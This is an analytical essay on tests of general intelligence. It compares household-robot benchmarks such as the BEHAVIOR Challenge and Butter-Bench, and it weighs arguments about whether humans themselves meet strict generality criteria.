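Even then, the criterion leaves out some of what people do with text. Limericks and opening offers in a negotiation aren't true or false. A system that can describe a good plan for organising a conference may still be unable to carry it out over three months as speakers cancel and the budget changes. A good answer also doesn't show how quickly the system could learn something new, which is what Chollet wants to measure. An examiner could test this by teaching the system an invented game and asking about it during the lesson.

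Before taking a false answer as evidence of low ability, an examiner should ask the question again in neutral terms, state the penalty for a mistake and make clear that "I don't know" is acceptable. If the system then answers correctly or abstains, its aims or habits probably caused the first answer. If it still confidently gives a false answer, even though the question contains all the necessary facts and an ordinary person with the same text gets it right, that is good evidence that the system lacks an ability people have.

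## How robots perform on arbitrary household tasks

A robot can do many chores well and still fail the household criterion, because "arbitrary" tasks in an unfamiliar home rule out most of the preparation that helps robots succeed. The robot must never have practised in the home, so it has to find out where things are and how the taps work. Someone other than the builders should choose the task after the robot is finished. Some of the objects should be new to it, such as a bin with a foot pedal if it has only handled bins with swing lids. The robot must work without remote control, and if it drops a spoon, it has to notice and pick it up.

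Remote operation is the hardest of these to detect. When a person remotely controls a robot to fold a shirt, this shows that the arms can fold shirts, but not whether the software can control them to do so. Occasional help also distorts a result. Suppose each chore takes 20 steps and an operator takes over for one of them. The robot then performs 95 per cent of the steps but completes no chore on its own. A useful trial report therefore gives the number of takeovers as well as successes.

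A video of a robot clearing one table can't meet these conditions. Viewers usually can't tell whether the builders had practised in that kitchen, whether a person was controlling the robot, or how many takes failed first. A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of five on average has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten takes. Even a genuine first take shows only that the robot can do one task in one home.

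### What a care robot has to do

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes replacing the Turing test with a much harder job. A robot would live with an ageing man and give him enough physical help to stay in his own home for ten or twenty years.

Much of a household robot's job is telling relatives, friends, delivery workers and unwelcome strangers apart, often without a clear view of a face. If someone enters a crowded room and a person in similar clothes comes out a minute later, the robot should be able to guess who that is. Tidying takes knowledge as well as the ability to grip things, since a used tissue on the floor needs different treatment from a sock.

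The physical work becomes harder as Rodney gets weaker. The robot has to help him out of bed and in the bathroom, supporting a body that is easily injured and may move unexpectedly. His speech also gets harder to follow. When he forgets a noun and asks for "the red thing over there", the robot has to work out which thing he means, even though red looks different under different lights. Brooks doubts that a robot could learn to interpret such requests from a large collection of other old people's speech, because each person makes up for missing words differently.

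Other parts of the job require judgement about people. The robot should sometimes encourage Rodney to do a task himself, because staying active is good for him, and sometimes stop pushing. If it notices that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor, it has to weigh his privacy against his health.

The robot would need good judgement to make that decision and enough physical skill to avoid dropping him. Brooks gives no pass mark and would judge the robot by challenging it for many years. Nobody could run this as an ordinary exam, but it shows that clearing tables and folding towels are a small part of what people do for each other at home.

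### Choosing a thousand activities

Researchers who choose their own test tasks can easily pick ones that suit their robots. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), by Chengshu Li and colleagues, avoided this by asking the public. Li's team collected about 2,000 activities from the instruction website WikiHow and from surveys of how people spend their time. They then asked 1,461 people in the United States to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much they wanted robots to do these activities, and got 50 ratings for each activity. The benchmark consists of the 909 activities with the highest ratings and 91 from an earlier version. The 1,000 activities include around 200 kinds of cleaning and more than 200 kinds of cooking.

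The survey of listed activities gives a broad and fairly impartial sample of what people want from a household robot. But it doesn't show how often they need that help, and it leaves out unusual requests that nobody thought to list. Publishing the list also lets developers prepare for every item on it.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly competition that uses some of these activities. A simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base works in simulated houses, where it may have to search several rooms, open cupboards, pour, wipe, slice and cook. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks in seven houses, up from 50 tasks in three. The organisers supplied 20,000 demonstrations, 200 for each task, of people operating the simulated robot. The demonstrations total 1,950 hours, an average of just under six minutes each.

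The ranking uses the Q-score, which BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies. If the goal is to have three plates in the dishwasher and the door shut, a robot that loads all three but leaves the door open scores 0.75. The full success rate counts only tasks where every condition holds at the end, so this attempt would not count.

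The organisers measured the final scores on hidden versions of the tasks. In He, Ye and colleagues' *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the runners-up list the official results alongside those of the previous year's winner:

| Team | Year and place | Tasks | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025, first | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star | 2026, first | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
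| IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 2026, second | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 2026, third | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 2026, fourth | 100 | 0.498 | 32.0% |

The winner's rate of full success nearly quadrupled in a year. He and colleagues' system had a Q-score of 0.588 in their own tests on the original 50 tasks, more than double the 2025 winner's, with a shorter time limit, so easier tasks don't explain the improvement. Still, the 2026 winner failed to finish the task in more than 1,000 of its 2,000 attempts, which covered 20 versions of each task.

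The developers also knew the houses used in these attempts. According to the organisers' site for the 2025 edition, *Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents*, the versions of a task differed in the robot's starting pose and the objects' initial states. In 2026, the developers had the full list of tasks and 200 demonstrations of each. The system built by He and colleagues receives a task identification number as well as a written instruction. A competition entry can therefore do well without being tested in an unfamiliar home or on an unexpected request.

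### How much of the score comes from specialisation

The entrants made good use of this advance knowledge. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective, adapted π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The team added hand-written rules to the model, including one that applied only to turning on a radio.

He and colleagues found that 17 of the 100 tasks for 2026 start in the same kitchen, where the robot sees much the same thing but has to do something different each time. They divided the tasks into 17 groups, so that no two tasks in a group start in the same room, and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, for each group. The adapters raised the rate of full success in their own tests from 21.3 to 26.9 per cent, though some of that gain may have come from the additional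 training. A household robot would not have a suitable adapter if its owner asked for something that fitted none of the groups.

The fourth-placed team's report, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), shows the effect more clearly. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, ran each of its configurations 1,000 times on the public versions of the tasks. A single model for all 100 tasks fully succeeded in 27.2 per cent of runs. Choosing a model and settings separately for each task raised this to 40.6 per cent. Adding a language model to monitor for failures and suggest corrections, along with diagnostic tools, raised it to 45.4 per cent. Choosing models and settings for known tasks therefore added almost three times as many percentage points as the language model and diagnostic tools.

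The same system had only 32 per cent full success on the organisers' hidden versions. The team attributes this to a memory limit that forced it to submit a much smaller language model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the team also submitted its action model without the language model, and it scored only 31 per cent. If this was the configuration that had scored 40.6 per cent in the team's own tests, most of the drop had another cause. The team had selected its public results from several batches of evaluations, which may have made them too favourable. The scores of He and colleagues hardly differed between their own tests and the organisers'.

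### Finishing the job

A system can get a high Q-score on a task it rarely completes. When storing food, the fourth-placed system satisfied 84 per cent of the goal conditions on average but completed the task only once in ten attempts. Its skill at one kind of cooking was also a poor predictor of its skill at another. It made microwave popcorn and hot dogs successfully every time, but cooked bacon properly only twice in ten attempts and never satisfied any of the conditions for making pizza.

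Long tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. The same team's action model completed 94 per cent of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of short tasks for two simulated arms. If a chore had twelve steps that each succeeded 94 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish the chore only 48 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, which can lower the success rate further. For example, a robot may pick up a book but hold it at an angle that won't fit the shelf.

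He and colleagues also describe how robots can lose track of a task. A kitchen counter can look the same before and after a robot has done something elsewhere, so the current view may not be enough to decide what to do next. They gave their system two images from the previous two seconds and a separate program that estimates how far the task has progressed. Across all 100 tasks, replacing a simple clock with this estimate raised the rate of full success only from 25.2 to 26.9 per cent. Losing track of the task may therefore be a small part of why the system fails, or the estimates may not be good enough to help much.

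Neither team divides its failures into perception, movement and planning, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. He and colleagues' success rate rises from about 41 per cent to 79.5 per cent if they count a version of a task as a success whenever any of their past evaluations completed it. This suggests that for many tasks the software could make the necessary movements but didn't do so consistently. Promotional videos benefit from the same kind of selection, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules forbid by requiring one attempt per version from a single run of the final system.

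### Passing the butter

A simpler robot makes it easier to separate planning from physical skill. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with no arms. The robot had to deliver butter from the entrance of a building to someone who had asked for it. The models decided where to go, looked at camera images and exchanged messages with people, while existing software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance.

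Researchers at the company Andon Labs divided this job into five tests and added a sixth that combined them. Each model attempted each test five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand also controlled the robot. They operated it remotely through a web page, with the same tools as the models, which makes the comparison fair.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
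|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in several stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

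Three other models did worse on average. One of them, Gemini ER 1.5, had extra training for controlling robots but scored 27 per cent, below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models made so few attempts at each test that a difference of 20 percentage points between two of them on one test means a single extra success. The gap between models and people is too large to be explained by the small number of attempts.

The six models failed most consistently at social understanding. When the recipient wasn't at the place marked on the map, none of them noticed and asked where the person had gone. Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Waiting for someone to take the butter was also the hardest test for people, but they passed it far more often.

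Some of the models' planning failures are not reflected in their scores. In the route test, the robot could travel at most four metres at a time, so the controller had to choose intermediate stops. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 per cent score to luck, because its repeated failures sometimes made the robot drift around the corner. In the butter test, Claude failed at spatial reasoning rather than everyday knowledge. It identified the bag that probably held the butter, but lost its bearings when it turned to get a better view, and gave up.

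Even this robot had problems with perception and movement. During testing, a model drove it towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge. But the robot's lack of hands can't explain the main result, because people completed nearly all the tests with the same machine. The models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

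Several teams have since used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, to control robots. These experiments are closely relevant to the household criterion because Astra's abilities extend far beyond housework.

He and colleagues report that Astra, used in a system from the SenseNova team, attempted all 100 tasks of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge once each and completed 37 per cent. The team measured this itself, so the figure isn't an official result. Astra had written guidance drawn from the human demonstrations. Even so, it came close to systems trained for these tasks with thousands of hours of computing. Preparation and execution took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task.

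*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra without demonstrations in a simulated one-bedroom apartment. Astra received a description of its robot, the view from the robot's cameras and requests that stated only a need, such as making breakfast before the resident leaves. These open-ended requests are closer to "arbitrary" than the competition's published tasks. Astra's main weakness was that it dealt with the object in the robot's hand but lost track of the rest of the home, including the robot's own arm and things it had already changed. The experiment illustrates this kind of failure but doesn't measure how often it happens.

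*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, reports that Astra often makes useful decisions about a task but can't control movement reliably. It had particular trouble coordinating the fingers of a robotic hand. Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts on a selection of manipulation tasks, and a similar combination succeeded in 38.7 per cent on tasks that also involved moving around. Across 50 attempts, Astra used 1.132 billion tokens when it controlled the robot directly and 625 million when a trained policy helped, which is still more than 12 million per attempt.

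Astra's results show that a general model can direct household work with little robot-specific training. They also show that specialised controllers act faster and handle contact with objects better, which is why developers still combine them with general models.

### Physical robots and the coffee test

Simulated houses leave out some difficulties of real ones, such as worn hinges and slippery packaging. The Shanghai team therefore also tested physical robots on 12 tabletop tasks, such as putting away a USB drive and organising a bookshelf, in settings that included a study, a kitchen and an entryway. The team's action model completed 139 of 240 attempts (58 per cent), and π0.5 completed 64 (27 per cent).

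The team counted these results itself and trained a separate policy for each task on 200 examples of that task. The comparison therefore shows how well each model learns a known task, not what π0.5 can do in a home that wasn't in its training data. It also leaves out the later π0.7, which Physical Intelligence presented in 2026 as a "steerable generalist" model, according to the references in *AdaRSI* (2026).

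One of the team's robots also made pour-over coffee in about four minutes. The experiment measured recovery at two steps where the robot often mishandled the filter. When the action model just tried again after a failure, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a component that accounted for what the robot had just done raised the successes to 94 and 82. Recovery evidently depends on changing the next attempt, which a robot can learn to do for a particular kind of mistake.

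The Shanghai robot already had a procedure for making coffee and didn't have to search a stranger's cupboards or work out an unfamiliar machine, so this wasn't an attempt at the coffee test. The team's simulated robot succeeded in one of ten attempts at a related task, setting up a coffee station in a kitchen.

A convincing attempt at the coffee test would use many houses chosen by someone independent of the developer. It would also report every human takeover and every failure, because success in ten homes out of ten is stronger evidence than success in ten out of fifty. The same standard should apply to any company's claim that its robot works in homes it has never seen.

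### What a failure reveals

A robot may fail to put a plate in a cupboard because its hand is too weak, its controller sends the wrong commands, its cameras miss the shelf, or its software has lost the record that it is holding a plate. Legg and Hutter count the body as part of the environment, so a weak hand is not evidence of low intelligence in their sense. A badly aimed movement may be evidence, because the software determined it.

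In the BEHAVIOR demonstrations, people controlling the simulated robot completed the tasks thousands of times, so the robot's body can't explain most of the programs' failures. A precise comparison between people and programs would also need to count people's failed attempts and limit people to seeing what the program sees.

Slowness hardly affects these scores, because the simulation pauses while the program computes. The 2026 rules allow one second of computing for every simulated step, and the simulated robot takes 30 steps a second. The longest task therefore allows almost 11 hours of computing for about 22 minutes of robot time. In a real kitchen, milk on the stove would boil over during such delays. This slowness is a serious failure for anyone who wants a useful robot, but it matters less for judging intelligence, since the same software on faster computers would make the same decisions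 sooner.

People disagree about whether poor control of movement also counts against a robot's intelligence. If intelligence means achieving goals in a wide range of environments, it includes choosing good motor commands. If it means reasoning and planning, a robot that knows where a plate should go but fumbles it is intelligent but lacks a motor skill. On the second view, Butter-Bench is more informative than the BEHAVIOR Challenge despite its primitive robot, because most of the failures involve planning, understanding people and working out where things are. For example, some models drew straight routes through walls even though they had a map.

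### What success would show after heavy training

Training on thousands of hours of housework wouldn't disqualify a robot that passed the household criterion. Brooks lets his care robot start with extensive knowledge of homes and families, and human carers have spent their whole lives in homes. The 1,950 hours of BEHAVIOR demonstrations equal about four months of a person's waking life.

The demonstrations cover only 100 tasks, however, or almost 20 hours per task. An adult who had never installed a smoke detector wouldn't need to watch someone do it 200 times. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, a robot that needs this much training for every chore isn't very intelligent, even if it does the chores well.

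An examiner could measure how far a robot's training carries over by comparing its scores on practised chores in familiar homes, the same chores in new homes, and new chores in new homes. A robot that scored 90, 85 and 80 per cent would have learned something general about housework. One that scored 90, 85 and 15 would have learned to cope with new homes but would still depend on having practised each chore. The BEHAVIOR Challenge measures only the first score, and no robot in it has yet completed half of its attempts.

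A robot with good results on all three might still be unable to do anything beyond housework, such as learning a board game or explaining a gas bill, though people ask for both at home. Testers would have to include requests like these among the new chores. Otherwise a robot trained in enough homes could pass even if it could do only the kinds of work its builders had prepared it for.

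## Whether humans meet the criteria

People fail both criteria if these are read strictly, which leads to an argument against each of them:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Humans fail the criterion.
3. So a system can be generally intelligent without meeting the criterion.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks general intelligence requires meeting the criterion must reject one of them. They can reject the first and accept that humans aren't generally intelligent, or reject the second by relaxing the criterion until people pass. Neither premise affects the claim that meeting the criterion is sufficient for general intelligence, because passing a test that people fail can still be good evidence that a system is generally intelligent.

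The second premise is true if the criterion demands perfection, since even the people who took TruthfulQA and Butter-Bench made some mistakes. "Humans" can mean individual people or humanity as a whole. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's list of 21 things a human being should be able to do, including changing a nappy, butchering a hog, writing a sonnet and programming a computer. Hardly anyone can do all 21, though many people can do each one. An examiner usually tests one robot or one chatbot, so the fairest comparison is with one person.

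### Are humans specialists?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejects the first premise. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. He distinguishes AGI from human-level AI, which would share human weaknesses. He imagines a company presenting an AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number and defending it as human-level because most people can't either.

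Under Yampolskiy's definition, humans aren't general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can. He gives several examples from before 2020, including programs that could tell from a picture of the back of someone's eye whether that person smoked, and others that could work out passwords from the sound of typing.

Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring points in the image. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and fitted a device that permanently shuffled the fibres. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. This is a plausible guess about the brain, but a computer program could probably undo the shuffling. Neighbouring points usually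 have similar brightness, so the program could work out which fibres were originally neighbours.

Yampolskiy's definition is too strict to be useful, because no machine could meet it either. For any program that tries to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The first program will be wrong every time, however long it practises, while a third program that contains a copy of the second can be right every time. For every program, there is therefore a task that it can't master but another agent can.

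Yampolskiy also argues that AGI, under this definition, is the same as superintelligence, and that this settles the debate about how quickly one would lead to the other. But renaming a human-level machine can't determine how long engineers would need to improve it.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make a more careful case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They distinguish two claims about human generality. One is that an average educated adult can already do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can learn to specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think that people who make either claim define generality by what humans do and then credit humans with it.

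Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that are fairly easy to write play much better. They add that bats and other animals navigate by echoes far better than people can. In their view, evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

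Carlsen's losses to computers show that people aren't the best possible chess players, but an agent can be general while being mediocre at everything it does, so the losses don't show that people lack generality. People can learn chess to a high standard with brains that did not evolve for it, which counts in favour of human generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn an impressive range of skills, so part of the dispute is about the word "general". They argue that the choice of word matters because it defines the goal of a whole field. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and could also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically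 valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. Their own definition has a similar problem, since someone still has to decide which tasks are important and test systems on them.

### General or universal intelligence

LeCun made the same point more bluntly when he called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Elon Musk both argue that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. They claim that a brain could likewise learn anything computable, given enough time, memory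 and data.

A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out any program by hand. The paper also makes up for a limited memory. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but many people could do it on paper in a quarter of an hour. Time is a harder limit. Someone who carried out one step a second for 16 hours a day would complete about 1.7 billion steps in 80 years, which is as many as an ordinary laptop does in about a second.

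Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, if a lamp is controlled by 40 switches, the switches can be set in about 1.1 trillion ways, and a rule has to specify whether the lamp is on for each one. Most such rules have no pattern, so a person would have to learn every case separately. At one case a second, that would take about 35,000 years.

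However, this argument also applies to machines. A large hard disk could store the rule for 40 switches, but the rule for 300 switches has more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. If failing to learn most possible rules makes people specialists, then every physical system is a specialist, including the adaptable AI that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

Hassabis's claim about learning has a different problem, which unlimited time and memory wouldn't solve. If a computer could simulate a brain, as the comparison with a Turing machine suggests, someone could write a program that always outputs the opposite of the digit the brain predicts. Its output would be computable, but the brain would never learn to predict it. The ability to run any program is also weak evidence of intelligence. A 1980s home computer could do this with unlimited memory, but nobody considers it generally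 intelligent.

Hassabis is right that general and universal intelligence are different. People lack universal intelligence, but within their own environment they learn to program computers, fly planes and design chemical plants, none of which their ancestors ever had to do. These abilities are better evidence that human intelligence is general than the comparison with a Turing machine is.

The two men disagree more about the word than about the AI of the time. Both said at Davos in January that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

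### No domains of stupidity

Armstrong's test requires that an agent not behave stupidly in an unfamiliar environment, but he admitted in *General intelligence test* that humans are stupid in many domains. He therefore treated general intelligence as a matter of degree, and thought that whether to call humans generally intelligent depended on taste and emphasis.

Several readers thought this made the test pointless. One imagined a world where anything that has happened before becomes less likely to happen again, so learning from experience misleads people. The reader asked what the definition achieves if humans and everything else would fail there. Another pointed out that people fail at much more ordinary tasks, such as finding a typo in a web page's code.

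The disagreement depends on what "stupidly" means, which Armstrong hadn't defined. One reader suggested it means failing to achieve a large part of one's explicit goals. By that standard, anyone who enters a hopeless situation behaves stupidly. A better standard would compare what the agent did with what it could have done, given what it could have found out. Losing money on a fair lottery one was forced to enter would then not be stupid, but reading the same line of code ten times without trying another method might be.

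In a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that humans are very far from being general intelligences. People can solve many problems presented in a form that suits human learning, but they would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated program would do. He also warned against relying on g, the statistical factor that psychologists derive from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. This correlation doesn't show that people are intelligent across all domains.

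Human failure to predict the random program shows little about humans in particular because, as a commenter replied, nothing with limited computing power can predict such programs in general. The same commenter added that people specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialised intelligence. Armstrong conceded that people are extremely successful, but suggested that a little understanding and planning might achieve a lot, especially as each generation builds on the last.

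Armstrong also described how a lopsided mind could be more powerful than an even one. Suppose a mind's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. A mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, while one with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the specialist gives more power for that effort. Armstrong invented these numbers, so they aren't evidence that specialists really give more power for the same effort, but the example shows that great power isn't necessarily a sign of generality.

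### Generality as a matter of degree

If generality has degrees, people can be generally intelligent without being perfectly general. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two MIRI authors, defends this view by comparing humans with other animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can descend miles underwater. Neither can do what the other does, but humans have built machines that go faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale.

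Machines can be compared in the same way. Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas the methods behind AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, also worked for chess and Atari video games. Those methods were more general than Deep Blue's, though they couldn't do everyday tasks such as fetching milk from a shop.

Societies deserve much of the credit for aircraft and submarines. A person alone on an island wouldn't build a submarine, but individual humans differ from other animals in their ability to learn from a society that can. A child from almost anywhere could grow up to be a pilot or a diver, and no other animal could learn both jobs.

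If Anyone Builds It therefore recommends asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. Suppose one person who moves to a new town memorises the routes from home to the office and the shops, while another studies a map. The first may be quicker on familiar journeys, but the second can reach places she has never been and avoid the traffic. Mice can learn their way round a maze, but people can learn stranger and more complicated things and combine what they learn better. According to the website, no mature theory explains or measures this difference.

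Treating generality as a matter of degree also explains why a single failure matters little. If someone scrambles a long random password with a cryptographic function and asks for the original, a two-line program that stores the password can answer immediately, while the world's best mathematicians can't. The program still isn't more general than the mathematicians. Similarly, no mind is perfectly general, but that doesn't mean humans, mice and chess programs are equally specialised.

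### People and a program on the same tasks

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried to compare people and a machine without favouring human knowledge. They gave the same abstract tasks to 20 people at a university and to Q-learning, a standard program that estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring. They wanted to see whether a test based on the same theory as Legg and Hutter's measure would work in practice.

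Each task took place on a small set of connected cells, which people saw as coloured squares. The player moved from cell to cell. Two other characters, Good and Evil, also moved between cells, each in a repeating pattern. Good left rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left penalties. People saw only neutral symbols and had to work out which character was which. The seven tasks had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each, for a total of 350 moves.

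The average reward per move could range from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0 in the long run. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead over people, so the experiment rules out a large human advantage on these tasks but not a small one.

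Neither did particularly well. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) ran several programs for 10,000 moves in a single eight-cell environment. A program that could see where Good and Evil would go next averaged about 0.83, while Q-learning slowly reached about 0.625. Q-learning needed much more experience than the short test allowed.

People and Q-learning were not compared on equal terms. The researchers chose Q-learning's settings by testing each of 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 moves, a total of four billion moves, while each person made 350. But people could carry what they had learned from one task to the next, while the program started afresh. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, and the correlation between complexity and performance was stronger for the program (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

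When people scored no higher than Q-learning on the test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough, because its results didn't reflect the real difference in intelligence. This is the argument from human failure applied to an actual test. They were confident that people are more intelligent, so they rejected the test that failed to show it. That is reasonable, since Q-learning couldn't have read the instructions. But a researcher who rejects every test that ranks people low can't then use the remaining tests to prove that people are general.

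A later way of measuring generality separates it from capability. It requires tasks sorted by difficulty and a graph of how often the agent succeeds at each level. Capability, C, is the area under this graph. The average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves is H, and the spread of its successes is

S = √(C × (2H − C)).

Generality is 1/S, so it is highest when an agent solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A home cook who succeeds at every task up to level 5 and none above it has C = 5, H = 2.5 and S = 0, which means unlimited generality. A machine that can do all the baking and nothing else succeeds at half the tasks on every level, including some that are too hard for the cook. It is as capable as the cook, with C = 5, but its H is 5, so S is 5 and its generality is only 0.2.

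In real tests, the measure often supports the idea that people are generalists, but not on every kind of task. On puzzles about finding a missing letter in a series, most of 48 people were more general than programs designed around one kind of pattern, even though some of these programs had high capability. Among 496 people who solved mazes, about 13 per cent did relatively worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. On the tasks with Good and Evil, the program was more general than the people.

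### When a test has several parts

A test that requires success in several areas can exclude most people even if each part seems fair. Philosophy Bear quotes Metaculus's easier definition, for "weakly general" AI, which also has four parts. A single system must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize. It must score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of identifying what pronouns refer to when grammar alone is not enough. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

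If half of all people passed each of the four parts, and passing one part did not affect the chance of passing another, about 6 per cent (0.5⁴) would pass all four. But abilities are correlated, which raises the share. It would be 20 per cent if the scores followed bell curves and each pair had a correlation of 0.5, and 50 per cent if the correlation were perfect.

Even if people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others, the share who pass the whole test can't exceed the share who pass its hardest part. Only about a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile on the SAT section, so at least three-quarters would fail the whole test, however good they were at video games. This supports Philosophy Bear's estimate that a solid majority of people would fail the easier version. Humans can fail even the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the people paired with GPT-4.5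 usually lost to it.

AI systems have met some of these parts, or come close. PaLM-540B scored about 96 per cent on the original Winograd test, though the Metaculus question requires a more robust version. GPT-4.5's results suggest that the Turing test part is within reach, but its conversations didn't follow the Loebner rules. The SAT and video game parts are harder to judge because they limit how the system learns. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, so a high score from a model trained on much of the internet wouldn't be enough. A program that needs thousands of hours to learn the game doesn't qualify either. A single system must also pass every part, so the separate successes of PaLM and GPT-4.5 can't be combined, just as a mathematician and a keen gamer couldn't pass by splitting the test between them.

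The household and truthful-answer criteria have far more than four parts. A person with an independent 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each of 20 household tasks would have only a 36 per cent chance of completing all 20. At least four possible repairs to the criteria would allow people to pass.

### Comparing with a typical person

An examiner can set the passing score at what a typical person achieves instead of requiring a perfect score. For the household criterion, adults would visit an unfamiliar home and attempt the robot's tasks within the same time limit. For the truthful-answer criterion, they would answer the same questions with the same reference works, and the examiner would count their correct and false answers.

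Majumdar objects that "human" doesn't specify a standard, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. A commenter on *General intelligence test* similarly notes that comparing a machine with students in a Turing test would be very different from comparing it with people chosen at random from the whole world. A human baseline avoids this problem by naming the group, as in "the median score of 200 adults from Leeds on these 500 questions", although the choice of Leeds is arbitrary.

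If the threshold were the group's median score and passing were necessary for general intelligence, half the group wouldn't be generally intelligent. A threshold that 95 per cent of the group reach would exclude only 5 per cent. The examiner should also apply the threshold to the total score, not to each task. If someone had to reach the median on each of 20 unrelated tasks, only about one person in a million would pass.

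Another participant thought it was a mistake to say that people fail such a test, because they are the control group and can't fail any more than the control rats can in a drug trial. This removes the second premise of the argument, but it also limits what a pass shows. A robot that matches the people from Leeds has shown that it is as good as they are at these tasks, but not that the tasks require general intelligence.

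### Allowing time to learn

A criterion can also test an agent's ability to learn. Never having descaled a kettle or rehung a door doesn't make a person unintelligent, and they could probably do either after an hour with instructions and the right tools. Under this version of the household criterion, the examiner picks a task that is new to the robot and gives it the same time, instructions and tools. For the truthful-answer criterion, the examiner gives the system a handbook on an unfamiliar subject and asks questions about it the next day.

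The criterion should require the agent to learn whichever task the examiner picks, rather than to know every task already. This fits human abilities much better, because most people can learn any one of a vast number of tasks but nobody has time to learn them all. Someone who spent a month on each of 1,000 skills would need more than 83 years. It also matches the advice in *If Anyone Builds It* to look at how much a system learns, and Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal to measure the speed of adaptation.

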